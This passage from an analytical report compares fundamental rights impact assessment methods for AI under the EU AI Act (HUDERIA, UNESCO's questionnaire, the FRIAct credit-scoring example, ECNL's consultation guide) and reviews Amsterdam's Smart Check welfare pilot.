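Mantelero's best-known objection concerns the number of people affected, which the institute divided into four bands: up to 10,000, up to 100,000, up to 1 million, and more than 1 million. Suppose a national health service uses an AI system that discriminates against people with a rare disease that only 5,000 people have. Even if the system harms all of them, the number falls into the lowest band. A fault that harmed 20,000 out of ten million patients would fall into a higher band. Mantelero would instead consider the share of the affected group that is harmed,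 as he does in his own method.

He is right that fixed bands put small groups at a disadvantage. But the total number of people affected matters, since a fault that denies treatment to 20,000 people does more harm than one that denies it to 5,000. The number was only one part of the severity score, so a very grave harm to the 5,000 patients could still have scored fairly high. The bands would have mattered most for small groups facing less grave harm, such as longer waits for an appointment.

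The adopted version drops the score.

| | Turing Institute's proposal (2021) | Adopted HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Up to 6 points | Scale, scope and reversibility, without points |
| Likelihood | Up to 4 points | Probability, without points |
| People affected | Four fixed bands | The number of people, and the share of each group |
| Combining the ratings | Addition | The user chooses a method |

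The Council of Europe's version of HUDERIA gives more weight to harm to small groups, such as patients with a rare disease, because it defines a group's exposure as the proportion of its members that a system harms. It advises users to consider severe harm to a few people as well as mild harm to many. Teams still estimate the total number of people affected, but that number doesn't lead to a fixed score. The examples range from a small charity's chatbot to a digital identity platform for more than 50 million people.

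However, dropping the score makes assessments harder to compare. One ministry could use Mantelero's matrices to combine its ratings while another added up points as in 2021, and both would be following HUDERIA. The same ratings might then lead to a finding of medium risk in one ministry and high risk in the other.

### Whether assessors can rate harm to democracy

Mantelero also objects to including democracy in such an assessment, because it's hard to define a benchmark for the level of democracy and to measure how much an AI system changes it. This objection applies to the adopted version too.

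HUDERIA's variables illustrate the difficulty. A city can reverse some of the harm to a family by paying the benefit it owes. But if a social media platform's recommendations have influenced how people vote, nobody knows what opinions they would otherwise have held, so it's unclear what reversing the harm would mean.

Some harms to democracy also harm the rights of particular people, and assessors can rate these in the usual way. If an election office's software might wrongly remove voters from the register, the office can estimate how many, test how often this happens, and check whether it could restore them before polling day.

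Other harm is easy to miss if assessors look at one person at a time. A platform that recommends misleading political stories slightly more often may have little effect on any one user, so an assessor would rate the gravity as low, but the combined effect on millions of voters could decide a close election. Similarly, if courts use software to assign cases, a government that secretly steered sensitive cases to friendly judges would damage judicial independence, even if no individual could prove that another judge would have ruled differently.

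There is therefore good reason to include democracy and the rule of law, but assessors can't treat them exactly like a person's rights. The Council of Europe partly recognises this by suggesting that, for democracy and the rule of law, assessors consider widespread and long-lasting effects on people, institutions and society. It doesn't say how widespread or lasting an effect must be to count as a high risk.

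Assessors can avoid part of the problem by rating a specific event. They can estimate how likely a chatbot is to give voters the wrong election date, and how many would see it, but they can't do the same for "weakening democracy". Gradual changes, such as a loss of trust in the courts, have many causes, and assessing them in a written argument would be more honest than giving them a label such as "medium". The interviews and fieldwork that Mantelero wants for very large projects could supply evidence for that argument.

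### UNESCO's questions for buyers of AI

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for government officials who buy AI systems, though developers can use it too. It is meant to help them check a system against the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in 2021, and to make more information about such systems public. It covers human rights and wider ethical concerns such as environmental sustainability and public understanding of AI.

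The officials begin with scoping questions. They must say whether they carefully considered ways to reach the same goal without an algorithm and, if so, why they prefer AI. They must also say whether they considered simpler AI methods. The Recommendation rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, so the officials check whether anyone could adapt the system for either purpose.

The officials then identify the groups the system is most likely to affect, including those with the least power to influence its development, and decide whom to consult. The second half of the assessment covers UNESCO's principles one by one. Under fairness, for example, they report whether anyone has tested the system on different groups and whether its accuracy varied.

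A buyer often can't answer such questions alone. UNESCO suggests sending some of them to the companies bidding for the contract and using the answers to help choose a supplier. Under the AI Act, a city may learn little about a model's errors from the provider's instructions, and questioning bidders is a practical way to address this weakness. The city also has more bargaining power before signing than afterwards. Bidders have a reason to give flattering answers, but the city can ask for test results and write the important promises into the contract.

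### Ratings without a rule for combining them

For each possible harm, the officials rate gravity, remediability (how easily people can recover) and likelihood on a four-level scale. They also list those affected and say how long the effects may last. But *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* points out that UNESCO doesn't explain how to turn these answers into an overall level of risk.

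UNESCO advises officials to give priority to the most severe harm and to harm that people can't recover from if help comes late, but these can be different harms. For example, a benefits model could cause a critical harm that is unlikely and easy to remedy, and a minor harm that is likely and permanent. The officials then have to decide for themselves which is the greater risk.

The scales are also easy to misread, because "very high" is the worst level of likelihood but "very low" is the worst level of remediability. UNESCO adapted its gravity scale from the Turing Institute's work, and the scale still mixes gravity with duration by describing critical harm as "enduring" and serious harm as "temporary". Mantelero's objection to the original scale, that a serious harm can be irreversible, applies here too.

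The lack of an overall rating matters less if officials use the tool mainly to question suppliers and plan safeguards. The requirement to describe, for each harm, the extreme cases in which officials would stop the system immediately is useful regardless of the ratings. A city that had committed in advance to a maximum share of wrongly flagged applicants would find it harder to explain away bad results.

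Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* describes government pilots in Peru and Paraguay. Institutions in Peru found that the method had to suit systems as different as an agricultural support tool and one for an energy regulator, and the pilot in Paraguay revealed gaps between the assessment and the country's existing rules. Participants asked for plainer language, an interactive online version, more environmental and social indicators, and separate modules so that each institution could focus on the parts it needed. These requests are sensible, but they concern the questionnaire, and Apolitical notes that the published accounts don't detail what the institutions changed afterwards.

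## An Italian bank's assessment of a credit tool

HUDERIA and UNESCO's assessment leave users to decide how to combine their ratings. FRIAct, developed largely at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, uses a formula to score each right out of 100. Seven of its ten authors work for the bank, and the others are legal scholars at Bocconi University in Milan and the Católica Global School of Law in Lisbon. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues published the method in 2025 as *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, with blank forms, an online tool and a worked example about LoanLens, a credit-scoring system.

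Credit scoring is one of the few private uses that Article 27 covers, so banks have a reason to prepare. Intesa Sanpaolo's *Fundamental Rights and AI Impact Assessment* (2024), an entry for a banking innovation award, describes a tool that first uses a survey to identify threats and then a matrix to measure the impact on each right. The bank's team then set out a quantitative method in a law journal article, *Fundamental rights and artificial intelligence impact assessment* (Bertaina, Biganzoli and colleagues, 2025). Four of its seven authors also worked on FRIAct, which Cosentini and colleagues call an evolution of the earlier method that also covers generative AI. The scales and formulas below are FRIAct's.

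### From answers to a score

The questionnaire starts with unscored open questions about the system's purpose, its users and the people it may affect. The team then answers multiple-choice questions on subjects such as data, transparency and human oversight, and gives each answer a risk level from 1 to 10. Often the answer only limits the level to a narrower range. For example, if the decision relies on the system but staff can override it, the team picks a level between 5 and 10. The team averages the levels within each section and then averages the sections, so a section with one question counts as much as a section with six.

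A team can't continue a FRIAct assessment if staff have no way to override the system's decisions, or if nobody has checked the input data for bias. This is one of FRIAct's best features, because good answers to other questions can't make up for such faults.

For each Charter right in the matrix, the team rates how intense the worst conceivable harm would be, how much effort it would take to remedy, and how likely a system error is to cause it.

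| Score | Intensity | Effort of remediation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Negligible | Trivial | Rare |
| 3–4 | Moderate | Modest | Unlikely |
| 5–6 | Serious | Substantial | Moderate |
| 7–8 | Severe | High | Likely |
| 9–10 | Catastrophic | Nearly impracticable | Almost certain |

Severity is the average of intensity and effort. Before launch, the team multiplies severity by likelihood to get an impact score of up to 100. After launch, it first averages the likelihood with a figure for "robustness", which is 10 minus the system's accuracy out of 10. A system that is right 80% of the time gets a 2. The team then rescales the questionnaire result to 100 and combines it with the impact score:

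final score = 0.3 × questionnaire result + 0.7 × impact score

A system passes if its final score for each right is below 50. Between 50 and 75, the developers must take measures to reduce or monitor the risk before they continue. At 75 or above, they can't develop the system as planned. Cosentini and colleagues call the weights "of course arbitrary" and say the same of the thresholds.

The pass mark is lenient. Suppose a system has a questionnaire result of 31, as LoanLens did, and the team rates a harm as severe (7), hard to remedy (7) and likely (8). The impact score is 56 and the final score is 48.5, so the system passes. For the final score to reach the threshold of 75, the harm would need a likelihood of 10 and a severity of at least 9.5.

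### How LoanLens passed

LoanLens is a fictitious tool that Cosentini and colleagues designed to be plausible. In their scenario, a bank already has a machine learning model that calculates a credit score from 1 to 100, using information such as repayment history, income, spending and wealth. The bank wants to add a chatbot based on another company's generative model. Loan officers could ask the chatbot for an applicant's score or have it search the application documents and ten years of customer history.

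The bank expects about 1,000 applications a week. A score of 40 or less is red and may lead to a higher interest rate or a demand for collateral. A score above 70 is green and may lead to faster approval. A loan officer makes the final decision but must give reasons for departing from the score.

The credit tool scored 3.1 out of 10 on the questionnaire, where lower scores are better. The deployment process section had the worst score, 7.5, because the generative model finds its own patterns in data and the bank had rejected a simpler, more explainable system as less accurate. Human oversight scored 1, the best possible, because officers make the decisions, receive training and can stop the chatbot at any time.

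Cosentini and colleagues then scored nine rights, giving each the same effort (2) and likelihood (1). The Italian law journal MediaLaws (2025) published the completed matrix separately.

| Right | Intensity | Severity | Final score before launch | Final score after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity; freedom to conduct a business; property; integration of people with disabilities; access to services of general economic interest | 10 | 6 | 13.5 | 18.6 |
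| Family and professional life | 8 | 5 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 17.0 |
| Liberty and security; marrying and founding a family | 6 | 4 | 12.1 | 16.5 |

LoanLens passed easily both times, so the method didn't require the bank to change anything. The bank's plans include monthly monitoring and controls on the chatbot's output. FRIAct also requires a detailed description of any questionnaire section that reaches 75 out of 100, which applies to the deployment process and, after launch, to the use of outside software. Cosentini and colleagues recommend reassessing the system at least every 12 to 18 months and whenever it changes significantly.

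The scores rose after launch mainly because the second questionnaire has an extra question about third-party software, on which LoanLens gets a 10. This adds 3 points to the score for every right, although the bank knew before launch that another company had built the generative model. Including the accuracy figure adds at most 2.1 points.

### One assumption behind every score

Cosentini and colleagues rated the likelihood 1 because they expect loan officers to catch the system's errors. That rating determined the result, because even the maximum severity of 10 would have produced a final score of only 16.3 before launch.

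On FRIAct's scale, a 1 means that the harm would occur only in exceptional conditions. Yet the bank requires its scoring model to be only 80% accurate, so it could misjudge 200 of the 1,000 applications each week. Some of these errors would favour the applicant, but for a 1 to be right, the officers would have to notice nearly all the others. They have to write a justification when they disagree with a score but not when they accept it, which gives a busy officer a reason to accept it. A real bank could count how often its officers correct a wrong score, but this bank is invented, so there are no corrections to count.

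The effort rating of 2 is also based on confidence in the officers. In FRIAct, effort mostly means the resources the organisation needs to correct a mistake, and an officer may need only a few minutes to reverse a refusal. But by then the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy. Mantelero's method measures the effort the affected person needs to recover, which could be much greater.

The chatbot's rating is also optimistic. Cosentini and colleagues put the risk of unexpected content at 1 because the chatbot answers strictly from the documents it receives. But the bank would accept a chatbot that gets one query in ten wrong, and the robustness figure covers only the scoring model. If the chatbot reported a missed payment that never happened, an officer might refuse the loan despite a correct credit score. Changing the 1 to a 10, the worst rating, would raise each final score by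 less than a point because the questionnaire averages so many answers.

### The rights left out

The assessment's most serious fault is that its matrix for LoanLens leaves out privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy. In the questionnaire, the same team warns that credit models can disadvantage people because of their race, ethnicity or gender, and that young applicants with short credit histories may be refused unfairly. FRIAct's guide to the matrix also includes questions about non-discrimination written for credit decisions.

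Cosentini and colleagues scored the right to marry and the right to liberty and security, which mainly concerns arrest and detention. The scores for elderly people and people with disabilities cover some discrimination, but nobody rated the harm to a migrant whose creditworthiness the model underestimates or to an applicant who can't find out why the bank refused a loan.

A longer list of rights wouldn't necessarily be better, since a team could fill it with remote possibilities. But the team should explain why it leaves out a right that is clearly relevant. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights identified by the AI Act and argue that AI can affect other rights too.

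### Can harm to a right be a number?

Numerical scores are useful to a bank, which may use dozens of models and has to decide which to examine first. The bank can set a score above which a senior manager must approve a model, track scores from year to year, and include them in the risk reports it already produces. Cosentini and colleagues also want a method that other deployers can reproduce.

Numbers also make an assessment easier to audit. For example, the published score after launch for family and professional life is 17.03, but readers can find a multiplication error in it. The severity of 5 times the probability of 1.5 is 7.5, not 6.75, so the final score should be about 17.6, as in the table above.

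Mantelero objects that experts can rank harm to rights but can't measure it. Cosentini and colleagues partly accept this, since they call the matrix "semi-quantitative", but they still average and multiply the ratings. A wrongful refusal rated 10 for intensity and 2 for effort gets a severity of 6, as does a harm rated 6 for both. FRIAct doesn't explain why these two should be equally bad.

This arithmetic can hide a harm. Suppose LoanLens almost always gives recent immigrants too low a score because they have short credit histories in the country. An honest team rates the likelihood of harm to non-discrimination as 10 and the intensity as 10, and keeps the effort at 2. The calculation then goes as follows:

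| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 6 | 6 |
| Probability | 10 | (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 |
| Impact score | 60 | 36 |
| Questionnaire result | 31 | 41 |
| Final score | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Result | Action required | Pass |

Immigrants fare just as badly under the model after launch. The score falls because the model is 80% accurate for applicants as a whole, and in the formula that accuracy offsets the near-certain harm to a minority. If a team using Mantelero's matrices defined the population at risk as immigrants, probability and exposure would both be very high, and the model's accuracy for everyone else wouldn't reduce either.

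But labels can also hide important differences. Suppose the bank compares two versions of its scoring model. One wrongly refuses 150 of every 1,000 applicants and the other wrongly refuses 60. An expert could reasonably say of both that harm "may occur", which is a medium probability in Mantelero's method. If the other ratings are the same, both versions get the same level of risk, and the label wouldn't change if the bank later went back to the worse one. Yet with 1,000 applications a week, the better version would wrongly refuse nearly 4,700 fewer people a year.

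After launch, this difference would affect FRIAct's scores only slightly, through the accuracy figure. If wrongful refusals were the model's only errors and the bank kept the likelihood at 1, the final score for dignity would differ by about 2 points out of 100. The bank would learn much more from the two error rates.

Mantelero is therefore right about how to assess gravity, and the bank about how to assess frequency. A team can count wrongful refusals for each group and set a numerical limit on them, while describing in words how serious a refusal is for the applicant. This would give the auditors figures to check without putting a number on harm to dignity, though it would be less convenient for a bank that wants a single number for each right.

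Mistaken refusals are also hard to count, because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. It can estimate the error rate from similar customers who did get loans, or by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject.

### What owners can show about their own systems

Staff who assess their own bank's system know better than outsiders where the data come from, how officers handle applications and what the bank can change. They can also explain their ratings. Cosentini and colleagues published their explanations for LoanLens, so readers can dispute the likelihood rating of 1 or the omission of some rights.

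The example shows that a team can complete FRIAct and that the calculation is easy to follow. It can't show that the method detects harm in practice, because Cosentini and colleagues invented the system, chose the rights, set the ratings and proposed the pass mark. They also invented the results after launch, and for accuracy they reused the 80% that the bank would require before deployment.

Owners may also mistakenly ask about risks to themselves. Under the right to vote and stand in municipal elections, FRIAct's guide includes the question of how a candidate's reputation affects "their perceived reliability as a borrower". This may matter to a lender, but an assessor should ask whether the system makes it harder for people to stand for election.

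A bank assessing a real system could provide much better evidence, including error rates for different groups, complaints, and records of how often officers overruled the score and whether they were right. A financial supervisor who receives a final score of 13.5 should ask for this evidence, starting with what supports the likelihood rating.

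## Which people are covered and consulted

Article 27 requires deployers to name the categories of people their system is likely to affect, but not to consult them. A bank's staff know how its software works, but an applicant knows better what a family goes through when it loses its house because the bank was slow to correct a mistake. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public authorities, covers both identifying affected people and consulting them. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group that investigates automated decisions, and the researcher Michele Loi contributed much of the guide's questionnaire.

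### Users, applicants and the people around them

When a city uses a model to select benefit claims for investigation, the users are its caseworkers. They know whether the scores make sense and whether they have time to check them, so assessors should interview them. But a false flag takes up at most an hour of a caseworker's time.

The applicants are the people subject to the decision. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or support decisions about them, so applicants should at least know that there is a system to ask about.

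Other people feel the effects indirectly. An applicant's children may go without new shoes while a payment is on hold, and a landlord may not get the rent. Some people entitled to welfare may never apply because they fear a home visit. They don't appear in the city's application data, so a team that studies only applicants will miss them. The duty to inform doesn't cover any of these people.

The last group speaks for others, and includes parents, trade unions, equality bodies and migrant organisations. They often see patterns that a single applicant can't. In ECNL's example, migrant organisations can warn a welfare office about language barriers, documents that don't match, and informal housing that makes honest applicants look suspicious.

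The AI Act doesn't define "affected groups". *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, uses the term for those who bear most of a system's consequences, directly or indirectly. One group it describes is prisoners in Catalonia, where the justice department has used a protocol called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether they will reoffend. The results influence decisions on parole, temporary leave and transfers. For years the authorities didn't tell the prisoners about RisCanvi, so nobody could have consulted them properly. Outside audits later found that it led to harsher outcomes for prisoners with mental health problems, addictions or very little money.

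Telling the prisoners would have been only a first step. Prisoners who hope for parole may not want to criticise the people who will decide on it, so assessors would probably learn more from former prisoners and defence lawyers, or from interviews by someone independent of the prison.

### When separate checks miss the harm

People are vulnerable when they are easier to harm than others or less able to recover. A group is marginalised when society keeps it at a disadvantage, for instance through prejudice or a lack of political influence. People are often both, but a well-paid lawyer who has just had a stroke is vulnerable without being marginalised. A wealthy member of an ethnic minority may cope easily with a late payment and still suffer from prejudice in the data.

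Lasek-Markey and Hogan want assessors to use the work of the legal scholar Martha Fineman, who argues that the law wrongly treats the competent adult as the normal case. In her view everyone is vulnerable, most obviously at the beginning and end of life. The European Court of Human Rights uses "vulnerable" more narrowly, for marginalised groups. Fineman's definition helps a welfare office notice circumstances that can make anyone vulnerable, such as a recent job loss. Because it covers everyone, it is less useful for deciding whom to consult first.

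The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the concept of intersectionality in 1989 to describe disadvantages that come from a combination of traits. The figures below come from an invented example in which a city tested its model on 3,000 applicants whose claims were all in order and counted how many the model flagged anyway.

| | Born abroad | Born in the country | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 48 of 200 (24%) | 72 of 800 (9%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
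| Men | 72 of 800 (9%) | 168 of 1,200 (14%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
| All | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 360 of 3,000 (12%) |

A model can wrongly flag women born abroad twice as often as the average applicant and still pass separate checks by sex and by origin. The checks find the same error rate for women and men, and for people born abroad and everyone else, because the model makes fewer mistakes than average about other women and about men born abroad. The model might flag women born abroad more often because it treats frequent changes of address as suspicious, and many of these women are live-in carers who move with every job.

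The city could find this problem by checking every combination of traits, but that soon becomes impractical. Five traits with three categories each produce 243 groups, many of them with only a few people. If the test had included 20 women born abroad and the model's true error rate for them was 12%, it would have wrongly flagged five or more of them by chance about one time in twelve. An organisation of domestic workers could tell the city which combination to look at, and the city could then collect enough cases to test it.

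According to Lasek-Markey and Hogan, the EU's Court of Justice has so far refused to recognise discrimination on combined grounds. One case concerned David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin whose pension scheme would pay his surviving partner only if the couple had married or registered a civil partnership before he turned 60. Ireland didn't recognise same-sex partnerships until he was past that age. The court found no discrimination based on age or sexual orientation alone, and it wouldn't consider the two together. It took a similar view in the cases of Muslim women dismissed for wearing headscarves, which involved both religion and sex.

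This creates a difficulty for Mantelero's method, which defines harm as an unlawful restriction of a right and uses court decisions as the benchmark. An expert who followed the court strictly might record no discrimination against the women in the table. Lasek-Markey and Hogan, by contrast, think that because these women might lose in court, it is all the more important for an assessment to catch the problem beforehand. Their position is more convincing, at least for prevention, because the team can report the 24% and add that the legal position is uncertain, and the city can correct the model without waiting for a judge.

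### Rights missing from the Act's list

Teams may also overlook people because they start from an incomplete list of rights. Recital 48 of the AI Act mentions 17 rights as relevant to classifying systems as high-risk. Lasek-Markey and Hogan match these to 23 articles of the Charter and point out that the recital omits equality before the law, freedom of thought and religion, the right to asylum, and protection against removal to a dangerous country.

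The last two omissions are odd, since Annex III covers systems that help officials examine asylum applications. FRA chose asylum as one of the five areas for its research on high-risk AI. An immigration office that worked only from the recital could assess an applicant's privacy in detail without asking whether a wrong score might lead officials to send her back to a country where she is in danger.

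The list also omits social assistance, which Article 34 of the Charter protects. Recital 58, on public benefits, does mention social protection, so careful staff at a welfare office would find it there.

None of this limits the legal duty. Lasek-Markey and Hogan accept that a FRIA should include the Charter's other rights, and they argue that AI can affect all 50 of its substantive articles, though not equally. A busy team may copy the recital and stop there. Examining all 50 articles in equal depth would be wasteful, but a quick look at each takes little time, and people who have been through the procedure can say which ones deserve more attention.

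### Consultation in the guide's five phases

ECNL and the Danish Institute call consultation the fifth phase, although it runs through the other four.

| Phase | What the deployer does | What it can ask others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | Decides who will do the assessment, when, with what resources, and whom to consult | Which groups and rights should have priority, and which questions to ask |
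| 2. Assessing and mitigating impacts | Develops scenarios of harm, rates severity and likelihood, and chooses safeguards | Whether the scenarios are realistic and the safeguards would work |
| 3. Decision and public reporting | Decides whether to use the system and publishes a summary | Whether the remaining risks are proportionate |
| 4. Monitoring and review | Checks whether the safeguards work and updates the assessment | What has happened to people since the launch |
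| 5. Consultation | Involves affected people or their representatives, experts and civil society throughout | All of the above |

The consultation method should suit the people being consulted. ECNL suggests interviews, focus groups, workshops, surveys and written submissions. A written submission is convenient for an equality body with lawyers on its staff, but a carer who works nights and reads the language poorly is more likely to take part in an interview with an interpreter.

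Outsiders can probably contribute most in the second phase. Suppose a city plans to give flagged applicants five days to send in missing documents before it delays their payments. A migrant organisation would know, as the team might not, that a replacement birth certificate from abroad can take months, so this safeguard would fail for the people who need it most. The city could accept another document in the meantime, or pay an advance.

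ECNL considers participation meaningful only if what people say can influence the outcome. The deployer should act on their input and report back on what changed. A strong assessment describes the input and how the team used it, and shows that the deployer was free to delay or abandon the system. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute adds that the team needs a mandate to advise against deployment and that someone at the top of the organisation should be accountable for the assessment.

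People who take part still have no veto. ECNL's guide lists times when they can contribute before and during the assessment, while the deployer designs safeguards, and after completion, but none specifically for the decision whether to launch the system. A city could follow the guide closely, hear from every group that the system is a bad idea, explain why it disagrees, and launch it anyway.

### What the law dropped

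The guide is voluntary, but the European Parliament had wanted some of this to be compulsory. Article 29a of its June 2023 text would have required deployers to describe the specific risks to "marginalised persons or vulnerable groups". Deployers other than small and medium-sized businesses would also have had to notify the national authority and relevant stakeholders and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people likely to be affected. The Parliament's examples included equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, employers' organisations and trade unions, and data protection agencies. Deployers would have had to give these bodies six weeks to respond.

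The final Article 27 contains neither the clause on marginalised persons nor the duty to consult. Deployers must still describe the risks to the categories of people they identify, but the article doesn't require them to look for the groups that are easiest to miss.

The dropped duty had weaknesses. A city could have complied by sending its plans to four agencies and waiting six weeks, without ever meeting a welfare recipient. Six weeks is also short for a volunteer group to understand a technical file and agree on a reply. Amsterdam's Participation Council took longer to advise on Smart Check. But an equality body that received every plan in advance could have objected to the worst ones, whereas now it may not hear of a system until people complain.

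Recital 96 still encourages deployers, particularly in the public sector, to consult others. Where appropriate, they "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in the assessment and in designing measures to take if risks materialise. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, builds a participatory assessment process for deployers on this suggestion. But "could" makes consultation optional, as stakeholder engagement is in HUDERIA. Lasek-Markey and Hogan cite a coalition of human rights groups, which concluded that civil society has no legally binding way to contribute.

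An organisation that was not consulted can still try to obtain the assessment afterwards. If the deployer is a public body, ECNL recommends sending it a freedom of information request first, because the supervisory authorities are bound by the Act's confidentiality rules. If the documents show that the deployer consulted no one, the organisation can use them in a complaint. This route is slower than consultation, and the system may have been running for months by then.

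### The proposals from Spain

Russo Botero and Scott want governments to make participation a normal part of the procedure. They worry that Article 27 leaves deployers to assess themselves by filling in a form. In their proposal, a deployer discusses the particular setting with people from inside and outside the organisation instead of relying only on closed questions. It answers their concerns and gives reasons for its decisions. It must always be possible to halt or refuse deployment if the system crosses a red line or the deployer can't show that the system's interference with rights is proportionate.

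They also call for funding, since a fair process costs more than an internal one, and for authorities that review assessments before anything goes wrong. In a separate policy brief, CECU (2025) suggests that expert panels, peers or specialised authorities carry out these reviews. When several ministries are involved, a joint committee should include civil society and rights groups. Citizens and organisations could complain through a procedure with clear responsibilities and follow-up.

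Independent review is perhaps the most useful of these ideas, because it doesn't depend on the deployer's goodwill. A reviewer could ask a city which groups it had consulted and what it changed as a result. But an authority that has to read hundreds of assessments would need many more staff. Reviewers who see only the file will also have trouble telling whether a well-written account describes a real discussion, though talking to two or three participants would help.

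### How Amsterdam consulted on Smart Check

Amsterdam did far more than Article 27 will require, and the outcome shows that a city can learn a great deal from consultation and still choose a different course.

The Algorithm Register names five documents that the city prepared for Smart Check:

- a data protection impact assessment
- an IAMA, the Dutch government's rights assessment
- an AI impact assessment called KIIA
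- a "BIO Quickscan", which concerns information security
- an "Ethical Guide"

Only the data protection assessment has a link, so readers of the entry can't see how the team rated the risk to each right or whether it recorded any outside objections. None of the five was an Article 27 assessment, because the AI Act became law after the project ended.

The city consulted its Participation Council at the end of 2021, about two years after it began designing the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the team explained the model's purpose, its data and variables, the bias analysis, and the effect on how staff worked. The members asked questions, then deliberated on their own. This was a serious consultation by most standards, but it came too late for the first phase of the guide, when the council could have discussed whether the city needed a model at all.

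In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop, partly because it thought the model would add little value. The developers treated this as advice on how to improve the project. They removed some variables and took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. The council's objection about proportionality remained, because improving the variables didn't address it.

According to the register's entry, tests before the pilot showed that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. The city also planned for three employees to handle each flagged case: one to check the flag, one to investigate and one to make the final decision. However, Lighthouse Reports found the new bias against women and Dutch applicants in the pilot that began in April 2023.

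Specialists disagreed about the project. In the investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, was excited about its potential to make the work more efficient and less biased. Hans de Zwart advised the city in November 2023 to end it. He argued that the risk of automating unequal treatment was inevitable and that the city hadn't shown the model was necessary and useful enough to justify it.

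That month the alderman decided to stop, because the city couldn't be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. Two parties on the city council, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session, held in March 2024. On 17 April the council agreed with the decision.

openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the development of the model. The removed variables support this. It is harder to show that the Participation Council's advice led to the end of the project, which came 20 months later and after a disappointing pilot. The alderman's reason overlapped with the council's concern about discrimination, but he didn't adopt its view that the whole approach was disproportionate.

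The council doubted that the model would add much, and by Lighthouse Reports' account it was right. It was less successful in identifying the source of the bias. Members objected to variables such as year of birth, but the pilot showed unequal treatment by sex and nationality, neither of which is in the data the register lists. A model can produce such differences through other information, such as housing or past benefits, and finding them requires a statistician.

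The Participation Council no longer exists. The city discontinued it in 2024.

### What participants know and what experts know

Mantelero claims that a FRIA must be expert-based. Lasek-Markey and Hogan agree that the ratings require expert knowledge of fundamental rights, but they still want affected people to take part. An assessment can do both if each group answers the questions it knows most about. A lawyer can judge how seriously a home visit interferes with the legal right to privacy, and a statistician can estimate how many applicants the model will wrongly flag. Someone who has waited six weeks for a payment can describe what it took to recover from the delay, and may know of consequences that the experts haven't imagined.

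Participants can also be wrong. People who have had a bad experience with one official may overestimate how common such experiences are, and a group may oppose a system because it distrusts the city for other reasons. The team should treat participants' reports as evidence to check, and do the same with experts' claims, since experts may never have filled in a benefit form.

The most practical objection is the time and money required. Five two-hour focus groups with eight people each take 80 hours of the participants' time, not counting the work of recruiting them, interpreting or writing up the results. The standard sessions in the Dutch pilots took a team of six only 30 hours in total. A small town could reasonably replace the focus groups with a few interviews and a call to the national equality body. ENNHRI argues that early advice from fundamental rights bodies could make drafting the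 Commission's template more cost-effective, because they have technical knowledge as well as information about the people affected. The same reasoning applies to individual assessments, although these bodies also have limited staff.

Consultation fatigue sets in when many organisations consult the same few people. A migrant organisation with two employees may have little time left to help migrants if a dozen public bodies each ask for its opinion on a new system. The employees will be especially reluctant to take part if the last meeting had no effect. Cities that buy the same product could hold joint consultations on the model and ask local groups only about each city's own procedures. They should also pay participants for their time, as they would pay a consultant.

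Token consultation wastes participants' time and can do harm, because the deployer can then claim public support. ECNL treats consultation that had no influence as a sign of a weak FRIA. Influence is sometimes hard to judge from outside, since a deployer may have good reasons to reject a suggestion, but the date of the consultation is easier to check. If a deployer signed the contract before inviting anyone, the participants could at most have changed the details.

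Deciding who counts as representative is also hard. A body like Amsterdam's Participation Council is likely to include people with the time and confidence to attend meetings in Dutch, and fewer people who were refused benefits or never applied. An organisation that speaks for a group can still overlook some of the people in it. A migrants' organisation run by men, for example, may know little about the live-in carers whom the model flags.

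No selection will be perfectly representative, but it doesn't have to be to find risks. One carer who explains why she has had six addresses in three years can reveal a fault in the model even if she speaks for nobody else. Representation matters much more when the city wants to claim that residents accept the system. A council of 15 is too small to support that claim, however carefully the city chooses its members, and the decision belongs with elected politicians who have read the objections.

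## Whether different methods and teams reach the same result

Two cities could consult the same carers about the same model and still produce different assessments, partly because they may use different methods. The last row of this table is the guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute.

| Method | Who assesses | What it covers | Whose views count | How they rate risk | Publication | If the result is bad |
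|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantelero's method | Experts, external ones for very large projects | Each right separately | Experts and the people concerned | Four ratings, three matrices | Depends on the user | A high risk is normally unacceptable |
| Article 27 | The deployer | Charter rights | Consultation is optional | No set scale | A summary, for most public bodies | No duty to stop |
| Catalan model | Staff, with FRIA experts | Each right separately | Mainly the experts | Mantelero's matrices | APDCAT published four cases | The team decides |
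| Horizon Europe note | Researchers, then ethics reviewers | Charter rights, beside ethics | Researchers and reviewers | Four levels | Reports go to applicants only | Conditions on the grant |
| Canada's AIA | The department | Rights among many other subjects | Consultation earns points | Points, then four levels | Yes | More safeguards, no ban |
| Dutch FRAIA | A mixed team of officials | Rights and other public values | A citizen panel is optional | Three colours, then proportionality | Depends on the organisation | Redesign, or a senior decision |
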